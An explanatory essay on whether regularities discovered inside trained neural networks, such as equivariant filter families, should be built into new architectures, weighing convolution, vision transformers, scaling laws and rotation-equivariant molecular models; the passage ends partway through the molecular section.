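# Should structure discovered inside trained models be built into future architectures?

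## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its architecture and its weights determine what it computes. The architecture is the wiring that designers fix before training starts: how many layers there are, which units connect to which, and which connections must share a value. The weights are the strengths of the connections, and there are often billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly nudging each one in the direction that reduces the network's errors on examples.

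Nobody decides in advance what an individual unit in a neural network will do, because units mostly acquire their functions during training. Interpretability researchers examine trained networks to find out what those functions are, and they keep finding regular structure, such as the same filter in many variants, units that specialise in copying, and layers that behave much like lookup tables. If training reliably produces a certain structure, should designers build it into new architectures from the start, or leave a general network to learn it again?

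### Filters that repeat

The standard example comes from image recognition, and *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it most fully. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. When such a network is trained on images, its first layer fills with Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one place and one angle. The same filter appears at many positions, because an edge can appear anywhere in a photograph and, with this wiring, nothing the network learns about the top left corner carries over to the bottom right.

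A convolutional network removes the need for that repetition. It slides one small filter across the whole image, so that a single set of weights serves every position. Put formally, the weight between a unit for feature *a* at one place and a unit for feature *b* at another depends only on the offset between the two places:

$$w_{ab}(p,q) = k_{ab}(q-p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two places, and $k_{ab}$ is the shared filter, which holds one weight for each offset.

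Shift the picture, and the pattern of activity inside the network shifts with it. The general name for this property is equivariance: transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way, or $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$ for a transformation $g$. Olah and colleagues credit convolution with a "massive increase in statistical efficiency", meaning that the network needs far fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. (How long that advantage lasts as data grows is a dispute of its own.)

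Convolution removes the need to learn separate copies of a feature for different positions in an image, but a network can still learn copies that differ in other ways. In InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, researchers found ten curve detectors that were rotated versions of one another, circle detectors at many sizes, colour detectors that differed only in hue, and dog-snout detectors in mirror-image pairs. When an image that activates one curve detector is rotated, the other curve detectors activate in sequence. The weights leading into each of these detectors are also rotated copies of a single pattern.

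From this they suggested, only as a possibility, that designers might use the kinds of equivariance that form by themselves to decide which kinds to build, and into which layers. Rotated copies are very common in the early layers of InceptionV1, but in later layers they become rarer and mirror-image pairs become common, so a designer who followed the evidence would not build rotation equivariance into the whole network. The copies are also imperfect. Some families are missing a member, and some units are wired slightly differently from their siblings.

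The researchers once trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in sixteen rotated versions and the other half had to respond identically however the input was rotated. It learned counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors in the original, which is decent evidence that they had interpreted the original correctly. The experiment is almost no use for judging performance, because they put no effort into tuning the network and its test accuracy was, in their word, "abysmal". They also hoped that built-in symmetry would make networks easier to understand, which is a separate reason for wanting it.

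The proposal has since spread beyond images. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability work on language models, describes moving from explaining models to designing them as an emerging direction. It also notes that models with transparency built in typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

### The argument for building in very little

A year before the work on repeated filters, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), published a short essay that supports the opposite view. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the premise that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. That premise still holds for AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the computing performance a dollar bought in AI chips rose about 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every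 1.7 years.

Researchers, however, mostly work as though their computing budget were constant. If it were, the obvious way to improve a system would be to build in what people already know about the problem. This is satisfying and brings quick gains, but the gains level off. Hand-made knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use, and adding it takes time away from work on methods that scale. Eventually a rival approach that relies on search (trying out very many possibilities) or on learning from data uses much more computation and outperforms it. The conclusion is that designers should build in only general methods that can find structure, not the structure itself.

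Sutton's evidence is four histories. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed edge and feature detectors. Sutton chose these cases and describes each in a paragraph without measurements, so they show that the pattern happens but not how often.

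The computer vision example also fits poorly with the essay's conclusion. The essay lists symmetries, along with space, objects and multiple agents, among the things designers should stop trying to build in. Yet it says modern vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution clearly builds in a symmetry. The essay leaves open whether convolution was just the last hand-designed structure remaining in 2019, or whether a small amount of very general structure is fine and the trouble starts with more detailed structure.

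Sutton's essay mainly argues against building in "how we think we think", so its argument may not apply to structure that interpretability researchers find in trained models. A family of rotated curve detectors, for example, comes from training and not from anyone's theory of their own mind. This is the best defence of the proposal, because the knowledge comes from the learning process that Sutton recommends. But the essay also calls for agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a symmetry that a person notices in one network and builds into the next is such a discovery. The symmetry also comes from a network of a particular size with a particular training set. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the structure that a smaller model learns is still right for a model trained with a thousand times the computation, which experiments can check.

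(Knowledge can get into a system through its training data as well as its wiring, which blurs the picture. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he called it "an interesting question" whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson at all, because they exploit massive computation and also absorb a great deal of human knowledge.)

### Ways of building something in

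Any finite set of examples is compatible with many different rules, so a learning system has to prefer some rules to others before it sees data. Its inductive bias is whatever creates that preference. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick et al., 2018) describes the usual tradeoff, in which a stronger bias reduces flexibility but also the number of examples needed. A bias that does not match the problem makes the system worse than having no such bias. A fully connected layer has a very weak bias, since any input may affect any output, while a convolutional layer has a strong one, since it treats nearby pixels as related and processes every part of the image in the same way.

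A hard constraint is built-in structure that training cannot undo, and convolution is the textbook example. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes how to turn a fully connected network into a convolutional one by deleting the weights between distant positions and forcing the remaining ones to share values. Training cannot restore the deleted weights, however much data it uses.

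A softer way to build in convolution is to keep all the weights and add a training penalty that grows with the size of the weights convolution would delete and with the differences between those it would tie together. The network then leans towards convolution but can depart from it where that fits the data better. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias and thinks designers should nearly always prefer it. Experiments with residual pathway priors, a method for softening architectural constraints, support this view. The softened models often matched a strictly constrained model when the symmetry held exactly and clearly beat it when the symmetry was only approximate.

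An optional part can have a similar effect to a hard constraint. The designer adds a component, such as a lookup table or a gate (a learned multiplier that can turn another component's output down to zero), and lets training decide how much to use it. An optional part that turns out to be useless wastes some memory and computation, while a hard constraint that turns out to be false leaves the model with an error that more training will not remove.

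Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It holds a list of numbers for each token and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, a set of attention heads moves information between tokens. For each token, a head divides its attention among the available tokens and copies information from them in those proportions. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The architecture fixes the number of heads and their arithmetic but not which tokens they attend to, so a designer could build in an attention pattern that trained heads are known to learn.

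### What built-in structure can do to a scaling law

To say whether a change of design helped, one needs a measure of performance and some account of how it moves with scale. For language models the usual measure is the loss, a number that is lower when the model gave higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula for the loss as a function of computation, data or model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

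$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used for training, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, because text is never perfectly predictable. The constant $A$ sets how high the curve sits above the floor, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, so changing $A$ moves the line up or down and changing $\alpha$ tilts it.

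Suppose the loss above the floor is proportional to $C^{-0.10}$, where $C$ is the training computation. Doubling the computation then lowers this loss by about 7%. If a new design's loss above the floor is 5% lower than the old design's at every scale, the old design needs $(1/0.95)^{1/0.10}$, or about 1.67, times the computation to match it. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. On a large training run, two-thirds more computation costs a lot of money, so even a 5% improvement in loss can be valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as something that may itself change with scale.

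A design could instead have no head start but an exponent of 0.12 rather than 0.10. After a million-fold increase in computation, the old design's loss is about 1.32 times the new one's, and the compute-equivalent gain has grown from 1 (no gain) to nearly 16.

Followers of *The Bitter Lesson* worry about a design that starts ahead but is later overtaken. Suppose its loss starts 5% lower than the plain design's, but its exponent is 0.09. The plain design catches up after a 169-fold increase in computation and leads from then on. The table compares these designs, with $C$ measured in multiples of the starting budget. The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain at the start and at a million-fold scale-up.

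| Design | Loss above the floor | Relative to plain, at the start | At 1,000× | At 1,000,000× | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $C^{-0.10}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better by a constant | $0.95\,C^{-0.10}$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.67, then 1.67 |
| Steeper | $C^{-0.12}$ | 1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1, then 15.8 |
| Ahead, then overtaken | $0.95\,C^{-0.09}$ | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.67, then 0.42 |

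Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 169-fold increase takes under four years and a million-fold increase about ten. The overtaken design could therefore show a real gain in honest experiments when it is published and become a handicap within a few years.

We can guess, though only roughly, which pattern a given structure should follow. If the structure saves the network from learning something once, the saving is fixed and matters less as the budget grows. If every larger network would spend the same share of its units on redundant copies, removing the copies should help by a constant factor at any size. If the structure doesn't quite match the world, the harm should show up late, once the model is good enough for that mismatch to cause a large part of the remaining error.

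Real scaling laws are messier than the example, particularly because the fitted exponent can depend on whether the formula includes a floor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the first large study of the subject, fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for computation without a floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. With a floor included, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, get one-sixth. A 5% lower loss is equivalent to about 2.8 times the computation if the exponent is 0.05, but only about 1.36 times if it is one-sixth. In the second case, the 5% must be a cut in the loss above the floor, which is smaller than the loss papers usually report. A percentage gain at one model size therefore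 cannot be converted into a reduction in computation without a fitted curve.

Researchers also disagree about whether architecture can change the slope of the scaling line, which is set by the exponent. The older evidence suggests it mostly cannot. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly mattered once its size was fixed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents follow from generic features of these models, such as the function that turns their scores into probabilities, so changing the architecture changes only the constants. They extend the prediction to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times.

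Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report the opposite for some designs. They fitted a separate training recipe for each architecture, so that no design suffered from settings chosen for another, and found that transformers that gain extra layers partway through training have a steeper line. The compute-equivalent gain was 1.55 at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 1.8 at about twelve times that, and their fit projects 2.7 at $10^{25}$. They agree that sharing weights between the repeated blocks does not improve the exponent by itself. Even if the projection is right, raising the gain from 1.8 to 2.7 takes more than 8,000 times as much compute, so a real change of exponent can be hard to see in the range that most academic experiments cover.

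In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the best performer could change with scale.

### Four questions for each case

Whether a particular structure belongs in the wiring comes down to four questions.

1. Did anyone see the structure in a trained model before building it? Often the order is unclear. Olah and colleagues say of repeated first-layer filters that they sometimes inspired new architectures and in other cases "easily could have". If the designers started from mathematics or a hunch, a success may vindicate the structure, but it is weak evidence that looking inside models is a good way to find designs.

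2. Did the designers impose it as a hard constraint or add it as an optional part? If a model is free to ignore a component and uses it heavily anyway, that is evidence in its own right. A constrained model has no such choice, and only its loss can show whether the constraint was a mistake.

3. What did it gain at small scale? The answer depends on the comparison as much as on the structure. A percentage of loss, a score on a benchmark and a compute-equivalent gain are different quantities, and a carefully tuned new design will beat a neglected old one for reasons that have nothing to do with the wiring.

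4. Did the gain shrink, hold or grow with scale? At the start of the table above, the design that is better by a constant and the design that is later overtaken have exactly the same loss. Telling them apart takes training runs at several sizes, with each design tuned afresh at every size, and this is the most expensive of the four questions to answer.

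## Convolution in image recognition

Counting the weights in a single layer shows how much convolution fixes in advance. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose a layer turns the photograph into one 32 by 32 map of 1,024 units, each responding to some feature at one position. If every unit is connected to all 3,072 numbers, the layer needs 3,072 × 1,024 = 3,145,728 weights.

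Convolution reduces the number of weights through two restrictions, locality and weight sharing. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) uses these terms. Locality limits each unit to a small patch of the image around its position. With a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, a unit has 27 weights (nine pixels in three colours) and the layer has 27,648. Researchers call a network with only this restriction locally connected. Weight sharing then makes all 1,024 units use the same 27 weights, so the layer has 27 in total. A practical layer produces dozens or hundreds of maps, each with its own small set of weights.

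### Where the design came from

Convolution would be an exact precedent for building interpretability findings into architectures if someone had noticed repeated filters in a fully connected network and invented convolution to remove the repetition. Olah and colleagues explain convolution in roughly that order, but they don't claim it was invented that way.

Convolutional networks were inspired by biology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found many that responded only to an edge at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a layered pattern recogniser that imitated this arrangement and repeated the same connections at every position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes using backpropagation, which is still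 the standard training method.

The structure of convolution came from a brain, not from a trained artificial network. Brains also learn, though, so this gives some support to the proposal to build learned structure into future architectures. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, recall that Bruno Olshausen and David Field later obtained filters much like those of the visual cortex from a learning algorithm that keeps most units silent at any moment.

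### Learning convolution from scratch

Researchers could in principle have discovered convolution by training an ordinary fully connected network, because a fully connected layer can reproduce any convolution exactly. In practice, such networks mostly don't learn it. Ingrosso and Goldt, summing up earlier attempts, write that fully connected networks trained to classify images develop none of the hallmarks of convolution unless researchers add specially designed penalties. This conflicts with the general statement by Olah and colleagues that the first layer of such a network fills with Gabor filters at different positions.

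In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) measured how much accuracy a network loses without the built-in structure. He designed a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with only one. Both end in two fully connected layers. He then removed weight sharing from each network to get a locally connected version, and removed locality as well to get a fully connected version. The table gives accuracy after 4,000 passes through the training data, on two standard collections of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

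| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 89.8 | 62.3 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.1 | 55.7 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 63.6 | 35.5 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 87.1 | 62.5 |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 85.9 | 62.0 |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 78.6 | 51.4 |

Most of convolution's accuracy gain comes from locality. On CIFAR-10, locality adds about 22 points of accuracy in the deep network and weight sharing adds under 4, while in the shallow network they add about 7 and 1. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the deep convolutional and locally connected networks have accuracies within 0.01 points of each other. Sharing adds less accuracy even though it reduces the number of weights by a larger factor. In the example at the start of this section, locality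 cuts the number about 114-fold and sharing cuts it a further 1,024-fold. Networks may not need the same detector in every corner of a small photograph with one object near the middle. Sharing could well help more on bigger pictures, which Neyshabur did not test.

A much less specific bias, a preference for few connections, can recover most of the locality when the network is trained on photographs. Neyshabur trained the shallow fully connected network with β-LASSO, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and removes the small ones. The penalty contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the result. The network nevertheless kept mostly local connections and reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, close to the hand-wired locally connected version.

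d'Ascoli and colleagues asked a different question: when during training does the constraint help? They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and, at various moments, copied its weights into a fully connected network that computed exactly the same function. Training could then change any of the weights, including those that convolution holds at zero. An ordinary fully connected network of the same shape reached 57.5%. One that began as an *untrained* convolutional network, and was free from the first step, reached 62.5%. A network released after about 20 passes through the data ended up above the convolutional network it came from, which had reached about 72%.

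In the released networks, weights outside the original patches made up at most 8% of the combined size of all weights, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. Good solutions therefore exist close to convolution, but ordinary training does not reach them from a random start. The experiment used a three-layer network and a deliberately plain training method, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The result suggests that a constraint can be most useful as a starting point that training later relaxes, which fits Wilson's case for soft biases.

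Ingrosso and Goldt got a fully connected network with one hidden layer to find convolution by training it on artificial images. The network learned to tell apart two classes of images, which differed in how quickly brightness varied from place to place. About half of its 100 hidden units developed filters confined to a small region. In larger networks, these filters together covered the whole image and resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. Sharp edges were essential, since no local filters appeared when the researchers substituted blurry images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels.

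Ingrosso and Goldt used 100,000 training examples per input pixel in the experiments where filters covered the whole image. ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs, has about 26 per pixel at the common resolution of 224 by 224. They do not show that so much data is necessary, but the difference helps to explain why nobody sees the effect in ordinary training.

This weakens the claim that convolution copied a learned regularity, and it also shows a weakness in the proposal to build in discovered structure. A designer in the 1980s who trained fully connected networks on photographs and built in only what they contained would probably have missed the most successful constraint in computer vision. A trained network may lack some structure because the structure is useless, or because training could not find it with the data available.

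### Fixed filters and built-in rotation

Convolution fixes which pixels each filter is applied to and leaves the filter's weights to training. The first layer of a convolutional network reliably learns something like Gabor filters, so a designer could fix those weights too. However, Neyshabur reports that simply replacing that layer with Gabor filters makes the network worse. The learned filters must therefore differ from Gabor filters in some helpful way.

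Scattering networks fix the filters in more than the first layer. These filters are wavelets, small wave-like patterns that are derived mathematically, not learned. The network records how strongly each wavelet responds and averages over a neighbourhood, which guarantees that a small shift of the picture barely changes the output. Scattering networks are appealing because no learned network offers this guarantee. For recognising ordinary photographs, though, Neyshabur counts Gabor filters among the expert-designed tools that learned convolutional networks have replaced. Gabor filters describe the first layer of a trained network well, but the details they leave out evidently add some accuracy.

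Designers can also leave the content free and share weights more widely. In at least one such case, observation came before design. Olah and colleagues trace a 2011 model, from a paper subtitled "One Gabor to Rule Them All", to the transformed copies of filters that people had seen in first layers. The model used a single Gabor filter, which it shifted, rotated and rescaled.

Taco Cohen and Max Welling generalised the idea to hidden layers in 2016 with group-equivariant convolution. The rule is that two connections must have the same weight whenever some chosen transformation $T$ turns one into the other:

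$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

If $T$ ranges only over shifts, this is ordinary convolution. If $T$ also ranges over quarter turns, the network applies each filter in four orientations. In the example above, 27 weights then produce four maps, where an ordinary convolutional layer would need 108. Deeper layers track orientation as well as position, so turning the picture moves the activity from one set of maps to another in a predictable way.

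The usual test is rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each turned by a random angle. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists an error of 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's original design and 0.68% for E(2)-CNN, a later network with a richer set of built-in rotations. The list includes no ordinary convolutional network, so it shows how much the constrained designs have improved but not how much the constraint itself helped.

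Photographs are a harder case because they have a right way up. Olah and colleagues did not tune their rotation-equivariant network, so we cannot tell from its results whether building in rotation equivariance helps or hurts.

### Convolution against transformers

For most of the 2010s the best image models were convolutional, usually variants of ResNet, a deep design with shortcut connections between layers. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried removing almost all of the built-in structure. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them as a text transformer processes words. Any patch can attend to any other from the first layer. The feed-forward blocks still process every patch in the same way, but the model has to learn which patches are neighbours.

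Whether vision transformers outperformed ResNets depended on how much data they were pretrained on. They did worse than ResNets of comparable size when pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. When pretrained on random subsets of JFT, a vision transformer slightly faster than a 50-layer ResNet did much worse than the ResNet with 9 million images and better with 90 million. With plenty of data, the transformers matched the ResNets' performance using roughly a half to a quarter of the computation.

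The team also built hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the image before a transformer takes over. Hybrids did slightly better than pure transformers at small computational budgets, but the difference vanished for larger models. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect convolution's help with local features to be useful at any size. The convolutional network seems to have spared the transformer from learning something it would only need to learn once.

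Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that many studies had compared new transformers with the original ResNet, an old design by then. They trained NFNet, a purely convolutional family from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images with budgets of up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. As the budget grew, the loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, as it does for language models. After further training on ImageNet, the largest network matched published transformers.

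| Model | Type | Pretraining cost (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45 |

This comparison is fairer to convolution than the 2020 one, but it is less exact than it looks in the table. Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracies from other papers and estimated how much computing time their training would have taken on the newer chips, for which NFNet was optimised. All four scores also lie within a quarter of a point of one another, near the ceiling, where ImageNet no longer separates good models well.

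Still, Smith and colleagues undermine the stronger reading of the 2020 result, that convolution holds a model back once data is plentiful. Neither study finds that convolution keeps its early advantage at scale. It remains disputed whether convolution ends up needing a few times more computation or about the same amount. Smith and colleagues say their finding supports the bitter lesson because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is a milder lesson than Sutton's, since the built-in structure did no harm.

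### What image models use now

The field has nonetheless largely moved to transformers. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) describes vision transformers as the standard image encoder in models that combine vision and language. The largest model in Meta's DINOv3 family (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025) is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, trained without human labels. It scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs. The slightly earlier *Perception Encoder* (2025), another Meta vision transformer, was trained on images paired with text and scored 66.0.

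The architecture's popularity does not prove that it is better. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla paired the same language model with different image encoders, all trained on ImageNet at the same resolution and supplying 196 image tokens. The best was VMamba, a state-space model, which passes information along scans of the image grid in several directions instead of using attention. Its small version scored 59.3 overall, against 52.0 for a small plain transformer and 53.0 for the best hybrid of convolution and attention. VMamba's scans follow the two-dimensional layout of the picture, so this result favors one kind of built-in spatial structure, at a small scale. In VMamba's largest version, its advantage in locating objects shrank sharply, though it still led the plain transformers.

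How a model is trained can matter more than its architecture. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), an entry to a contest in labelling every pixel of outdoor scenes, compares encoders under the same demanding recipe. A DINOv3 transformer with 840 million weights scored 74.7%. SwinV2-Giant, a transformer with 3 billion weights that confines attention to local windows, scored 66.1% after ordinary supervised training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored 70.4% after learning from DINOv3 and 68.6% after learning by filling in hidden parts of images.

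Convolution remains a sensible choice on phones and other small devices. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate their largest one. They chose ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks, for some of these because many chips run convolutions efficiently and engineers know how to store convolutional weights at low precision. The ConvNeXts can be compared with the other smaller models at nearly equal computation on ObjectNet, which tests recognition of objects in unusual settings, and ADE20k, which tests labelling every pixel.

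| Distilled model | Weights (millions) | Billions of operations per 512 × 512 image | ObjectNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 | 81 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| Transformer, S+ | 29 | 79 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
| Transformer, B | 86 | 216 | 64.1 | 51.8 |

At about 80 billion operations each, the convolutional network recognises objects better, while the transformer labels pixels better and has a third as many weights. A larger transformer with as many weights as the convolutional network does better on both tasks but needs more than twice the computation. All three models learned from the same very large transformer, so the convolutional network benefited indirectly from a model without its constraints.

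Convolution has its clearest lead when models are trained from scratch on little data. In *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained 64 image encoders from scratch for a tree-pruning robot, which must decide which pixels belong to a tree and how far away they are. The dataset had 2,400 pairs of rendered images from 50 scenes. The best encoder was a convolutional network, and hybrids of convolution and attention had the best median score of any group. Three of the four plain transformers ended up labelling almost everything as tree, and the two largest were the worst.

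This is what one would expect from the 2020 experiments, but it calls for some caution because the test set contained only five scenes and every encoder had to use the same learning rate. In addition, 25 of the 64 encoders collapsed, not all of them transformers, and older convolutional networks ranged from second place to almost last.

### Learned locality and learned symmetry

There is good evidence that transformers that catch up with convolutional networks have learned much the same structure, at least for locality. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the early layers of their trained models consistently attended only to nearby patches. Such heads were less pronounced in the hybrid models, where convolution had already processed the neighbourhood. The model also learned the layout of the image, giving similar position codes to patches that were close together.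 This probably explains why hand-made two-dimensional position codes brought no improvement.

However, vision transformers do not always learn locality. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, summarise earlier work by Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who found local heads in large vision transformers trained on 300 million images but not in equally large ones trained on ImageNet alone. A smaller transformer did learn some locality from ImageNet, so locality seems to depend on the amount of data relative to the size of the model.

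Santiago Toledo and Martínez then looked for an easier route. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and switched several popular training techniques on and off. Only CutMix mattered. This form of data augmentation pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes the labels in proportion, so the model has to recognise things from fragments. They measured the average distance over which a head attends, on a scale where 0 means that each patch attends only to itself. The most local early head scored 0.024 or less in every run with CutMix and at least 0.21 in every run without it.

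Those heads are local, but they do not compare a position with its neighbours as a convolutional filter does. On this experiment's 8 by 8 grid of patches, the nearest neighbouring patch is about 0.10 away. In the most extreme case, a head with an average attention distance of 0.008 must keep at least 92% of its attention on its own patch. CutMix made some heads attend mostly to their own patch, which is useful and easy to arrange, but this is weaker evidence for learned convolution than the word "locality" suggests.

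Equivariance is harder to see in attention patterns, so Gruver and colleagues measured it from the outside. The idea is to shift the input by a tiny amount $t$, undo the shift in the output, and see how fast the answer drifts from the original:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{g_t^{-1}f(g_t\,x)-f(x)}{t}$$

Here $g_t$ is the shift and $f$ is the network. A perfectly equivariant network scores zero. The same formula works for rotation if $g_t$ turns the image slightly.

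Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance in 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate models were more equivariant, and at a given accuracy convolutional networks had no significant advantage over transformers, even for shifts, the symmetry that convolution is supposed to provide. BlurPool, an architectural change that smooths the image before shrinking it, reduced the equivariance error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced it more.

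Convolution guarantees that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, but this is exact only for whole-pixel shifts in a layer that keeps its resolution. Real convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their maps and pass every value through a non-linear function. Both steps can produce detail too fine for the grid, which then shows up as a false coarse pattern that moves the wrong way when the picture shifts, an effect known as aliasing. The network as a whole therefore follows the constraint only approximately, even though each layer's weights follow it exactly. Some of the apparent success of transformers at learning symmetry thus reflects the modest standard that convolutional networks set.

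Rotated MNIST is a stricter test, because its symmetry is exact and designers have built networks specifically for it. Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images and trained it further on the rotated digits. Its error was 1.14%, half that of Cohen and Welling's original network, though the best specialised design still made about 40% fewer mistakes. The result shows that extensive pretraining can substitute for much of the built-in symmetry, but it took more data than the specialised networks used.

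Learned symmetry also weakens on unfamiliar data. Every kind of model that Gruver and colleagues tested was less equivariant on new images than on its training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike anything in training. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Gruver and colleagues advise designers to be more selective about building in symmetry for ordinary photographs, where small and approximate symmetries are usually enough. They expect exact constraints to remain valuable where a symmetry holds perfectly and a model must extrapolate, as with the rotation of molecules.

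## Rotational symmetry in models of molecules

A molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. This symmetry is exact, unlike those of photographs, so if any built-in symmetry stays useful as models grow, this one should. Physicists knew the rule long before anyone trained a neural network, so the case mainly tests whether built-in structure stays useful at scale. It is only secondary evidence on whether designers should copy what they find inside trained models.

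Most of the evidence comes from machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are networks that predict the total energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' elements and positions. They learn from many calculations made with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method that is accurate but slow. The trained networks are fast enough to simulate how the atoms move.

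### What rotation demands of a model

Let $x$ stand for the positions of all the atoms, $R$ for a rotation and $E$ for the energy. The rule is that $E(Rx)=E(x)$. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy as the atom moves, $F=-\nabla E$. Differentiating both sides of the rule with respect to $x$ gives $R^{\top}\nabla E(Rx)=\nabla E(x)$, and therefore

$$F(Rx)=R\,F(x)$$

If a force pulls an atom to the right, then after the molecule is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, an equally strong force pulls the atom upwards. The molecule's energy is invariant under rotation, and the forces on its atoms are equivariant.

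The simplest way to build in rotational symmetry is to give the network only quantities that rotation does not change, such as the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds. The predicted energy then cannot depend on the molecule's orientation, and forces computed from the energy's gradient rotate with the molecule.

A more elaborate design keeps directions inside the network but sorts its features by angular order, written $\ell$. A feature of order 0 is a plain number, and a feature of order 1 is an arrow with three components. A feature of order $\ell$ has $2\ell+1$ components, which mix among themselves in a fixed way when the molecule turns. The design puts hard constraints on how the network can use these features. The network may add features of the same order, multiply a feature by a plain number, or combine two features through the Clebsch–Gordan tensor product, whose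 results again have definite orders. It may not apply an ordinary non-linear function to each component of an arrow separately, because the result would depend on the choice of axes.

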